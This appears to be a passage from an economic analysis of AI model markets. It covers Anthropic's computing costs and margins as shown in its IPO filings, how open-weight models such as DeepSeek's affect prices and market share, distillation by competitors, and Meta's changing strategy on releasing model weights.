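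This is safe only while sales keep growing. Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027 to match the third quarter, when it took in $1.72 for each dollar it spent on computing. Sacra estimates that sales were running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. If they stayed at that level, Anthropic would have $10 billion left after paying for the computing, but its other costs are about $23 billion a year, excluding the donation matching.

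If customers instead cut their spending to $40 billion, Anthropic would fall about $52 billion short, more than a third of the $147 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit. These estimates are rough because the other costs include share-based pay and some of the $69.8 billion may pay for capacity that Anthropic will use later.

Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap from both sides. It offers business customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts that set a minimum spend and cannot be cancelled. These resemble the committed-spend contracts in Bergemann and colleagues' pricing model, which are meant to get more money from heavy users. Anthropic also needs them to make its income more predictable.

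Some of Anthropic's purchases are also easier to cancel than their size suggests. Its contract with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Ending it would save Anthropic $37 billion a year at the planned rate of $3.1 billion a month. But Anthropic would then have less computing capacity if demand recovered, and SpaceX could also end the contract when Anthropic needed the capacity most.

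SemiAnalysis considers Anthropic's commitments manageable. It put about $500 billion of commitments against annual sales of $80 billion, a ratio of roughly 6 to 1, whereas OpenAI had once promised $1.4 trillion on sales of $20 billion, or 70 to 1. The later total of $895.4 billion raises Anthropic's ratio to about 11 to 1. SemiAnalysis also expected Anthropic to hold about $200 billion in cash after the IPO.

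Suppliers finance some of these purchases. Anthropic is to cover chip rent with $42 billion of notes to Broadcom, a chip company that helps design Google's processors. Under the contracts, the notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Both arrangements help Anthropic grow now but give suppliers a claim on its later income.

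### Pricing power or a conduit to chip and cloud companies

Investors can read these accounts in two ways. SemiAnalysis considers Anthropic's business model one of the best in existence. The half-year figures support its estimate that Anthropic keeps nearly 90 cents of each additional dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Revenue rose by $15.1 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers rose by only $1.4 billion. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo also treats the margin as an answer to people who doubted that AI companies could make money on their models.

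There is also some evidence that Anthropic has pricing power, since competition had forced only small price concessions by the third quarter. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so other changes, chiefly heavier use, must have added about $6 billion.

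Price cuts understate what customers gained, though, because newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer with a fixed amount of work keeps that saving, but customers as a whole seem to have spent it on having Claude do more work.

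The less flattering reading is that Anthropic collects money from customers and passes most of it on to the owners of chips and data centres. In the first half of the year, it spent 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure. Resellers received another 6 to 10 cents, so the companies that supply computing and sell Claude in their marketplaces received over 60 cents in total, while Anthropic made an operating loss.

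Third-quarter revenue was $5.4 billion higher than in the second quarter, but computing costs were $4.3 billion higher, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Expensive short-term contracts explain part of this, and cheaper capacity may bring the share down again.

The largest cloud companies benefit in several ways. Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run. These companies charge a fee on those sales, rent computers to Anthropic and own shares in it. Google also sells competing models. The cloud companies' 60 cents are revenue, not profit, but they receive the money whether or not Anthropic ever earns a profit.

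The two readings differ mainly in whether they treat research as an investment or a running cost. The 85% margin shows what the business would earn if Anthropic could stop training new models. But if it has to keep training them to keep its customers, the relevant margin is the 42% left in the third quarter after all computing costs, before salaries.

Research seems to be mostly a running cost, because customers pay mainly for recent models. About 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models that Anthropic had released since April, according to SemiAnalysis. A model therefore earns most of its money within months, and a developer that stopped training new ones would soon lose customers. Competitors are close behind or ahead. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out two days after the prospectus,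 beat Opus 5.5 on several tests.

So the conduit reading describes 2026 better. Anthropic can charge far more for its models than they cost to run, but it spends nearly all of the difference on staying ahead. Buyers of its shares are betting that this will change. It could if revenue, which grew faster than the research budget between the first and second quarters, continues to do so for several years.

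Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this was distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Keeping the weights private slows distillation but does not prevent it, and Anthropic earns its usual margin on the tokens used for it, even though they may help a rival undercut it later.

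### What customers pay, and what they get for it

Half of the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. SemiAnalysis estimates their average spending at under $8 a month per employee, which is less than the cost of ten minutes' work at $48 an hour.

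With bills this small, most large customers have little reason to bargain hard or switch, which helps Anthropic keep its prices up. Their spending also has room to grow. But these bills are averages, and spending varies widely between users. According to SemiAnalysis, the heaviest 5% of business users cost their employers about $18,000 a year each, at least 20 times as much as the average user who does no coding.

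Customers have still complained about cost. OpenAI's Sam Altman called corporate worries about AI bills "the most fair criticism of AI so far" when Anthropic first filed for an IPO, confidentially, in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Of those companies, 40% reported cost savings of less than 10%.

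That result is less damning than it sounds. If the percentages refer to a company's total costs, a saving of even 1% would be more than ten times what the average large customer pays Anthropic. But they may refer only to the costs of the tasks where companies tried AI, and those savings might not cover the combined cost of tokens, staff training and new software. The survey also covers AI in general, not only Claude.

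An AI consultant also told Axios about a client who had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter. This is compatible with no customer exceeding 10% of revenue over the full nine months, but the story is second-hand and the amount may well be exaggerated. Smaller accidental bills are easy to believe when customers pay by the token and software agents determine how many tokens they use.

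This also makes the 900% retention figure harder to interpret. Customers who spend nine times as much as a year ago presumably think they gain from Claude, and this is the best evidence in the prospectus that they do. But some may still be experimenting, or may not yet know how much it saves them. Anthropic's accounts do not show whether customers gain, because they record what customers pay and not the wages or other costs that customers avoid.

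Companies that sell software built on Claude have more reason than a bank or a retailer to watch token prices, because tokens can be one of their main costs. They also have more reason to worry about depending on a supplier that may compete with them. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers. Spending on AI across the economy can keep rising while individual customers like Spellbook shift away from a supplier.

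### What publishing Claude's weights would have changed

If Anthropic had published the weights of every Claude model on release, other companies would have sold access to them for little more than the cost of running them. Suppose they had charged 20 cents, a third more than Anthropic's own serving cost, for what Anthropic sold for a dollar. The business customers who paid $13.1 billion in usage fees in the first half of 2026 would have paid $2.6 billion for the same work, saving $10.5 billion. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because other hosts might not run the models as efficiently as Anthropic does.

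Anthropic could not have repeated this for long. The $10.5 billion is more than the $6.5 billion it spent on computing beyond serving customers. Without that income, it would have needed investors to pay for each new model, and few would have done so without a prospect of profit. Customers would have gained a great deal at first and then waited longer for better models, unless a government or another company had paid for the research.

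Chip and cloud companies could also have lost business, even though an open model needs as much computing as a closed one. Serving customers accounted for only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill, so if the research had stopped, use of the published models would have had to grow about 3.7 times to replace the suppliers' lost sales. With prices down 80%, it might have grown that much, but the suppliers would have replaced one very large customer with uncertain demand.

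A delayed release would have cost Anthropic much less. By the third quarter, models from before April brought in about 20% of revenue, or $3.4 billion. Publishing their weights at the start of the quarter would have put that revenue at risk, along with some sales of newer models, because some customers would have settled for an older model at a fifth of the price. SemiAnalysis says that many users of the older models are large companies that buy through Amazon's marketplace and need internal approval to change models. With the weights public, Amazon could have kept serving them the same model without sharing the payment with Anthropic.

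## DeepSeek and its rivals: what open models do to prices and savings

Anthropic has never published Claude's weights, but several other developers publish theirs, and most of the strongest open models now come from China. Prices and sales of these models show how cheap AI becomes when any company can host a model, and how many buyers take the cheaper option. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to both questions when it released its R1 model in January 2025.

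### Prices after DeepSeek R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI already sold access to a reasoning model, o1, but kept its weights private. DeepSeek let anyone download R1. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), DeepSeek also sold access to R1 and a related model, V3, at about a tenth of what established developers charged.

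Zhang and colleagues found little sign of a price war on OpenRouter, a marketplace where application builders can reach hundreds of models through a single API. If AI models were interchangeable, other developers would have had to cut their prices at once. But in the eight weeks from 20 January 2025, the researchers counted 17 price cuts among 246 paid models, including five on DeepSeek's own models and three on Meta's. The models that had been most expensive compared with DeepSeek's became 9% cheaper on average, a small change when a competitor charges 90% less.

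Prices fell mainly because developers released new models. Zhang and colleagues' price index, which holds capability, speed and other features constant, fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026. At that rate, a level of capability that costs $10 per million tokens costs $2.90 a year later, but usually only from a newer model. The prices of models already on sale rose by about 11% a year, weighted by use, so a customer who stayed with the same model saved nothing.

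Closed developers also contribute to this fall by releasing cheaper models. But open models also make the companies that host them compete with each other. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90 companies had run models for OpenRouter's customers by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) reports that in late 2025 customers could buy DeepSeek V3 from 16 hosts but GPT-5 only from OpenAI and Microsoft.

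DeepSeek has also raised its own prices. At the end of August 2026, it nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash, one of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter. It also reversed most of a 75% price cut it had made in June on a larger model, V4 Pro. Zhang and colleagues describe the V4 Flash increase as the end of a promotional launch price. Because the weights are public, customers could look for a cheaper host.

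### How far open models trail closed ones, and what they cost

Nagle and Yue measured how long open models took to match the best closed model of the day. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the average time fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Tests of coding and conversation showed a similar trend.

More recent figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who combined dozens of benchmarks into a single capability scale. One unit is the standard deviation across the models on sale. The best open model was 0.76 units behind the best closed one in early 2024 and 0.39 units behind in spring 2026. The best models improved by about one unit a year, so the lag shrank from roughly nine months to four and a half.

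Benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform, though. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture* treats the gap as small, but one reader replied that Chinese models are falling further behind. The reader, who had helped write a proposal for a publicly funded European AI lab, cited a May 2026 US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and suspected Chinese developers of reporting inflated scores. Inflated reports would not distort the scale that Zhang and colleagues use, because an independent firm, Artificial Analysis, ran the tests behind it. But developers can train a model to do well on familiar kinds of test question, which would make the true gap on customers' own work larger than four and a half months.

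Open and closed models differ much more in price than in benchmark scores. Demirer and colleagues compared the input-token prices of 152 models on sale in December 2025. They used a regression to hold other features constant, including each model's score on an index of eight benchmarks, its age, its developer and how much text it could take in at once. They found that open models were 87% cheaper than similar closed models, which they round to 90% in their summary.

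Different versions of the calculation give discounts of 85–91% for open models, but the estimate is less precise than this range suggests. Once the regression adjusts for the developer, the estimate depends on the few companies that sell both open and closed models, and the margin of error runs from about 67% to 94%. Open models are clearly much cheaper, but the data are too imprecise to show whether they cost a third as much as closed models or a tenth as much.

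Some individual price gaps are even larger. In spring 2026, MiniMax M2.5, which Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe as the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Opus was also more capable, so only part of that 22-fold difference is a premium for being closed.

### How much of the market open models have

Most estimates of open models' market share come from OpenRouter, and they disagree.

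| Study | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | 21% on average | 4% |
| Demirer and colleagues | January 2025 | 25% | – |
| Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | 45% | – |
| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | 25% | – |

In Demirer and colleagues' weekly data, open models' share rises well above 30% in the middle of the year, although they write in their introduction that it stayed below that level. They attribute the later fall to Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed coding model that Elon Musk's xAI released in August. One popular model can therefore move the share by many percentage points within months.

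The two studies also report different results for the summer of 2025, when they cover the same marketplace. Free use may explain part of the difference. In the first half of 2025, free offers accounted for about a third of the tokens that Zhang and colleagues could match to known models, so the result depends heavily on whether a study counts those tokens.

Open models have probably gained ground since then. The price changes that Zhang and colleagues list for August 2026 imply that DeepSeek V4 Flash carried about 23% of OpenRouter's tokens just before its price rose, and V4 Pro carried nearly 4%. Together, the two DeepSeek models had a larger share than all open models had in December 2025.

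Open models bring in little money even when they process a large share of tokens. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost about 16% as much per token as closed ones, weighted by use. At that ratio, open models that processed half of all tokens would receive only 14% of spending. People can therefore disagree about whether open models are winning, depending on whether they measure tokens or dollars.

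Larger datasets from OpenRouter confirm that many people use open models. Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens with OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to a summary in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), Aubakirova's team found substantial use of open models, and a lot of coding and role-play across the marketplace. Borri and colleagues had records of 380 trillion tokens, from January 2024 to April 2026, and estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI model use.

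The other 98% may look quite different. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so they may be more willing than most to try an open model. Large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly missing, as are people who run open models on their own computers, whose use isn't recorded in any company's sales figures.

### Why buyers still pay for closed models

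Closed models are better at hard tasks, and some buyers care a great deal about that. Zhang and colleagues estimated how a model's share of use depends on its capability and price. All else equal, a one-unit advantage on their capability scale multiplies a model's share by about 15. The effect is strongest in programming, which accounts for about half of the tokens OpenRouter has classified by use, and very weak in trivia.

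Their estimates also indicate how much extra a closed developer can charge for its lead. The table gives the closed model's price, as a multiple of the open model's, at which the two would be used equally. The first column of results uses the price sensitivity that Zhang and colleagues estimate by comparing different models. The second uses the higher sensitivity that would make sellers' observed margins profitable.

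| Open model's lag | Buyers respond weakly to price | Buyers respond strongly to price |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 weeks | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| About 4½ months (spring 2026) | 4.7 times | 1.8 times |
| About 9 months (early 2024) | 20 times | 3.0 times |

The second column of results, which uses the stronger response of demand to price, is more believable. With the weaker response, a developer could increase its revenue by raising its prices, and it is hard to see why none had done so. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the lower estimate is too low, because expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss. With the stronger response, the lead that closed models held in spring 2026 justified paying not quite twice as much for them as for open models. This accounts for part of the price difference but leaves much of it unexplained.

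Buyers already choose cheaper models for easy work. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation, the work of making web pages rank higher in search results. Most tokens went to models well below the best available. A buyer who needs product descriptions translated gains little from a more capable model.

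Reliability is another possible reason. All hosts of an open model run the same weights, but their service differs. Demirer and colleagues found that 14% of hosts took more than five times as long to start answering as the fastest host of the same model. Hosts can also save money by limiting the length of inputs or storing the weights less precisely, which can make the answers worse. A customer who picks the cheapest host may therefore get a worse product than they expected from the model's benchmark score.

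Switching costs and habit probably matter more for large companies than for OpenRouter's customers. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the companies buying models through Microsoft's cloud used only one model in a typical month, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their use to a single model. On OpenRouter, Borri and colleagues found that the average account had used more than five models. Zhang and colleagues found that new models there reached coding applications within about a week of release.

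That contrast is evidence against habit as the main explanation. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code, and they often try new ones, yet most of their money goes to closed developers. They apparently value something in those models that prices and benchmark scores don't reflect.

Buyers do not seem to object to openness itself. When Zhang and colleagues held capability, price and developer constant, open weights had no clear effect on a model's share of use. Buyers may instead distrust particular developers, for example because they worry about sending data to a Chinese company. Renting the same weights from an American host would address that worry but not a fear that the model itself is biased or insecure.

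### The $24.8 billion of forgone savings

Nagle and Yue estimated the cost of these preferences. They looked for cases in which customers used a closed model although an available open model was cheaper and had higher benchmark scores, and calculated how much those customers would have saved by switching. On OpenRouter alone, the savings for 2025 would have been $104–146 million, or 57–80% of everything its customers spent.

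To estimate savings for the whole market, they multiplied these percentages by its size. No one knows that size exactly, so they used three estimates, from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion. The resulting savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. Their preferred figure of $24.8 billion combines the smallest market estimate with a mid-range savings rate of about 70%.

The calculation assumes, based on benchmark scores, that the open model in each pair is at least as useful as the closed one. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that buyers may have good reasons to disagree. They present the $24.8 billion as the implicit value of everything they could not measure, including brand, trust and the cost of switching, so it should not all be read as waste.

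A small difference in quality can cancel the saving from an open model. Suppose again that a closed model does a task for $10 that would cost $100 in wages. An open model that is 70% cheaper does it for $3, saving the buyer $7. But if a person has to redo the task whenever the model fails, each extra failure costs $100, so the saving disappears if the open model fails seven more times per hundred tasks than the closed one.

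| Cost of the closed model for a $100 task | Saving from switching | Extra failures per 100 tasks that cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.70 | 0.7 |
| $10 | $7 | 7 |
| $30 | $21 | 21 |

The less a model costs relative to the work, the less sense it makes to switch to a cheaper one, especially for expensive professional work, where tokens are a small part of the cost. A cheaper model is much more likely to save money on bulk work such as sorting messages, where a mistake costs a few cents.

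A large part of the estimate also depends on one developer. According to Nagle and Yue, Anthropic received $2.7 million of the roughly $4.3 million that OpenRouter's customers paid to the ten largest developers in one week of September 2025. Much of the $24.8 billion would disappear if programmers preferred Claude because it was better at long coding jobs than its scores on short test questions suggested, but the estimate would be more reliable if they preferred it only because they were used to it.

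The cost of switching reduces the savings further, and customers may have to pay it more than once. A company that spends $100,000 a year on a closed model would save about $5,800 a month by moving to an open one. If the move cost $50,000, the savings would take almost nine months to cover it. By then the closed developer would probably have released a better model, and the company would have to decide again which to use.

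The estimate could also be too low. Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's customers are unusually open to alternatives, so other buyers may be passing up even larger savings. The estimate leaves out any gains from adapting an open model to a customer's own needs. If many customers did switch to open models, closed developers would have to lower their prices, which would save money for the customers who stayed with them.

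Zhang and colleagues value open models differently, using the choices buyers made rather than assuming that benchmark scores capture everything. They estimate that the narrowing of the gap from 2024 to 2026 gave application builders a benefit worth 18% to 49% of annual spending. If that applied to a market of $35.1 billion, the gain would be $6 billion to $17 billion a year. This estimate covers the benefit of better open models, not the savings buyers have passed up, so it does not refute Nagle and Yue. But it suggests that open models can be worth billions to buyers even if most of the forgone savings are not real.

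Share prices provide some indirect evidence about the value of the best models. Borri and colleagues ranked US companies by how closely their shares moved with growth in AI use. The companies most exposed to the use of closed models later outperformed the least exposed by 0.52% a week. For open models the difference was 0.23%, which could be due to chance. Investors seem to connect companies' gains more with closed models than with open ones. But the study covers only two years of an AI boom, and it cannot show whether the exposed companies were saving money with AI or benefiting from enthusiasm about it.

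### Whether lower prices lead buyers to spend more

A fall in prices benefits buyers, and it can also help sellers if buyers use far more in response. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A price cut raises total spending if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one.

Demirer and colleagues compared hosts that sold the same open model on the same day, so differences in model quality could not distort the result. They found an elasticity of 1.11, meaning that a host that cut its price by 1% sold about 1.1% more tokens. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

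This figure overstates how much total use would grow if all prices fell. Some customers a cheaper host gains were already buying the same model from another host, so their purchases add nothing to the total. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

The difference matters a great deal when the price falls by 90%. If the elasticity stayed at 1.11, customers would use about 13 times as many tokens and spend 29% more in total, so cheap open models would expand the business of chip and cloud companies along with everyone else's. At 0.7, customers would use five times as many tokens and spend half as much, keeping a large part of the saving. It is a stretch, though, to apply estimates from small price differences to a cut this large.

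Over several years, use has grown far more than short-run estimates would suggest. OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. The average price per token fell by only 17% a year over that period, because many buyers used the savings to move to better models. That decline is too small to explain most of the growth, which came mainly from new customers, more capable models and AI agents, which use many more tokens per job than a chatbot does.

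### How much developers charge above cost

Open models also make it possible to estimate a developer's markup. If an outside host can sell a model at a certain price without losing money, the developer could presumably run it for about the same amount. Anything the developer charges beyond that is a markup on the model itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared prices for 43 open models sold by both the developer and at least two outside hosts. The developer charged more than the cheapest host in 86% of daily observations. At the median, the developer's price was about 3.7 times the cheapest host's, which implies a gross margin of 73%.

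| Developer | Median gross margin implied by the cheapest host's price |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 83% |
| Mistral | 66% |
| Moonshot | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% |

These margins are surprisingly high for models that competitors can copy for free. Some of Alibaba's customers probably already use its cloud and do not want a second supplier. Others may trust the developer to run its own model properly.

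However, the figures are list prices and do not measure how much each developer sold. A developer may keep a high price on an old model that hardly anyone buys from it. The cheapest host may also be slower, run a less precise version of the model or lose money to attract customers, which would make the true margin smaller. DeepSeek's 10% may be the better guide to what a developer can charge for an open model when it wants a large market share.

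The same method does not work for closed models, because no outside host can offer them at cost. Anthropic's accounts provide some of the missing evidence, showing a gross margin of 85% in the first half of 2026. That is close to Alibaba's figure, but Anthropic earned it on billions of dollars of actual sales.

High margins do not last long on any single model. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter's revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers take about four fifths of the lost share, the developer's own newer models take most of the rest, and price cuts account for almost none of the loss.

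A developer therefore has to earn back the cost of a model quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a 60% margin, a model's annualised revenue a month after launch has to be roughly three times its development cost. A $1 billion training run would require about $3 billion a year. In practice developers spread the cost over several models, because the data and methods behind one help to build the next.

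### Distillation: how selling access can help rivals catch up

Anyone who can buy access to a closed model can try to distil it by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training their own model, usually called the student, to produce similar ones.

The answers are cheap compared with the research behind them. At Anthropic's list price for Opus 5.5, a hundred billion output tokens cost $2 million. Training a leading model costs between $100 million and $1 billion, by the estimates Zhang and colleagues use. Distillation costs more than the tokens alone, because the competitor also needs a decent model to start from, computing power to train it and people who know which questions to ask. It can still cost far less than making the original advances.

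Distillation copies a model only partly, because the student model learns only from the answers it sees. It may imitate the original well on common tasks but fail on unusual ones, which could be one reason some models do better on benchmarks than in everyday use. A developer can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning behind an answer, limiting each account's usage, or closing accounts that send suspicious patterns of questions. But each measure can inconvenience honest customers, and a determined competitor can spread its questions over many accounts.

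The three ways of deploying a model protect its developer from competitors to different degrees. Anyone with the weights of an open model can generate as many answers as they can pay to compute, and no one can cut them off. Competitors can also get answers through an API, but the developer can watch for abuse and charge for every token. If the developer uses the model only in-house, competitors have little to learn from except the developer's finished products.

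It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing gap is due to distillation. Nagle and Yue attribute the faster progress of open models to greater investment by Chinese developers and to Meta's releases, which would also narrow the gap. But even a modest effect from distillation would matter commercially. In the table of price premiums above, cutting the lag from nine months to four and a half reduces the premium buyers will accept from 3 times to 1.8 times, even when the closed model has not changed.

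### Will the value flow past the developers?

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that developers of leading models will keep little of the value they create. Customers can switch APIs without losing a network of contacts, as they would if they left Facebook. Open models limit how much the leading developers could charge even if they stopped competing with each other. And the developers have to spend whatever they earn on the next model, because one that keeps its profits instead will soon fall behind.

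They compare this to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI's chief engineer on the project won a Nobel Prize in 1979. By 1980 the company needed a rescue because it had spent its income from the invention on trying to stay ahead.

They think the money will go to the companies above and below the developers in the supply chain. Chip production is the tightest constraint. They cite a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips took 9% of the output of one of the most advanced production lines at the chipmaker TSMC in 2025, and would take 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. At the other end, they expect organisations that use AI to gain, because reorganising work is harder than buying a better model. For example, a tax office can already use AI to flag suspicious returns, but it still has to justify each decision legally and handle appeals.

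They conclude that countries without a leading developer should jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the best. The model would be meant to keep the market competitive and provide a fallback if the leading developers restricted access. Taxpayers would cover the research costs that no single company could recover from an open model.

The market data support some of this argument. Individual models lose their value within months, and most of a customer's savings from falling prices come from new competitors. Anthropic's accounts also fit the comparison with EMI so far, since the company spends nearly all of its large margin on staying ahead of competitors.

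But the data suggest that the premium survives easy switching. OpenRouter is about as close as a real market gets to the one Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe, and closed developers still received 96% of the money spent there in mid-2025. Anthropic earned more than any other developer in 106 of the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues examined for this comparison, even as newer models replaced its older ones. They estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40–50% a year, far slower than the 96% fall in a single model's share of revenue. A developer that keeps releasing good models can therefore keep its customers for years.

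The premium also depends on the kind of work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say that intelligence is rarely what holds an organisation back, though they allow that coding may be an exception. Coding makes up half of the market on OpenRouter. More buyers will have reason to pay for the best model if AI agents take over more work like programming, where one mistake in a long chain of steps can ruin the result. If most new uses are more like translation, open models will take them at prices close to the cost of computing.

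A closed developer could keep a lasting price premium and still lose money. Suppose a closed model sells for 1.8 times the price of an open one, the open one sells for what it costs to run, and both cost the same to run. The closed developer then keeps 44 cents of each dollar of revenue for research and everything else. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 40 cents of each dollar on computing other than serving customers. At that premium, it would have had about 4 cents left to pay its researchers and all other expenses, which would not have been enough.

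## Meta and Z.ai: how developers that release weights try to earn from them

A developer that publishes its weights still has to pay for training, but it gives up exclusive control of the model, which is the main thing that lets Anthropic charge far more for Claude than Claude costs to run. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can cover the cost of training from advertising, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, has to earn it from its models. In 2026 each company released one open model that anyone may use freely and a larger one with conditions attached.

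### Why a company gives away a costly model

Releasing a free model can raise a company's profit on something else it sells. Nvidia is the clearest example, because every open model needs chips and Nvidia sells them. According to the investor Tunguz, it has committed $26 billion over five years to open models and related infrastructure. Tunguz sees this as a defence against closed developers and cloud companies controlling access to AI.

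Meta sells advertising, and AI models are one of its inputs. When it publishes a model, outside engineers find cheaper ways to run it, and Meta can copy their methods. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports a 3% speed-up from new code on one AMD chip. If Meta spent $10 billion a year on inference (an invented figure), a 3% speed-up across all of it would save almost $300 million.

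An open model also limits what rivals can charge, because their customers can threaten to switch to it even if they never do. Patience (2026) writes of open models in *Edition 15* of the newsletter *Patience on AI* that "they don't need to win market share to set the price." Meta earns nothing when a closed developer has to lower its fee, but that developer then has less to spend on researchers and on products that compete with Meta's.

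Small developers mostly gain attention from releasing weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, kept its first Kimi model closed but published the later ones because few people had adopted it, according to the blog Interconnected. Programmers in the US gradually discovered the open versions, and in July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 made the front page of the New York Times. This attention attracts investors and brings customers to the developer's own API. But Moonshot had too few computers to meet demand and had to pause new sign-ups.

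### Meta's changes of course

Meta's Llama models were free for most businesses from July 2023, when Llama 2 came out. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse.

Few companies were that large, so the rule mainly gave Meta leverage over its biggest competitors, some of which also run clouds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that month that cloud companies reselling Llama should give Meta part of the revenue, though he did not expect much money from it soon. In a filing that became public in 2025, lawyers for a group of authors suing Meta over copyright wrote that Meta did receive a share of the revenue of companies hosting Llama.

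Llama had a middling reception, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In April 2026, Meta replaced it with a closed model, Muse Spark. At first only selected partners could use its API, which made Muse Spark "even more proprietary" than rivals' paid models, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

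Meta then tried to compete on price, selling the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, for less than most models of similar ability. Zuckerberg complained that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can subsidise its models with advertising revenue, which developers that depend on API sales cannot do.

Meta also offers Muse Spark 1.2 customers a discount if they choose its "Contributor" plan, which lets Meta train on everything they send and receive. Vercel, which resells access, describes the plan as the same weights at a much lower price. Tunguz puts the discount at $1.24 per million tokens, so Meta gives up less than half a cent for a 3,000-token exchange. Many large companies cannot accept the offer because their contracts forbid suppliers to train on their data. The plan also works only if Meta runs the model, because customers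 of other hosts send Meta no data.

Meta returned to open models in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the US needed open models to compete with China's (Fortune, 2026).

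Others saw more commercial motives. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta was responding to customers whose AI bills had surged and who wanted control of their models. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), the essay was meant to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, its strongest model, without releasing its weights, and three days later published Muse Spark Open with open weights. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Wonder closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Security could justify withholding any strong model, but performance is harder to interpret as a reason. It may mean that Meta considered Wonder too good to give away.

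When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it promoted the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home. The model fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Seven companies, including Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI, offered it through an API from the first day. But Meta released it under its own licence, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use it for free, which implies that some have to pay or negotiate.

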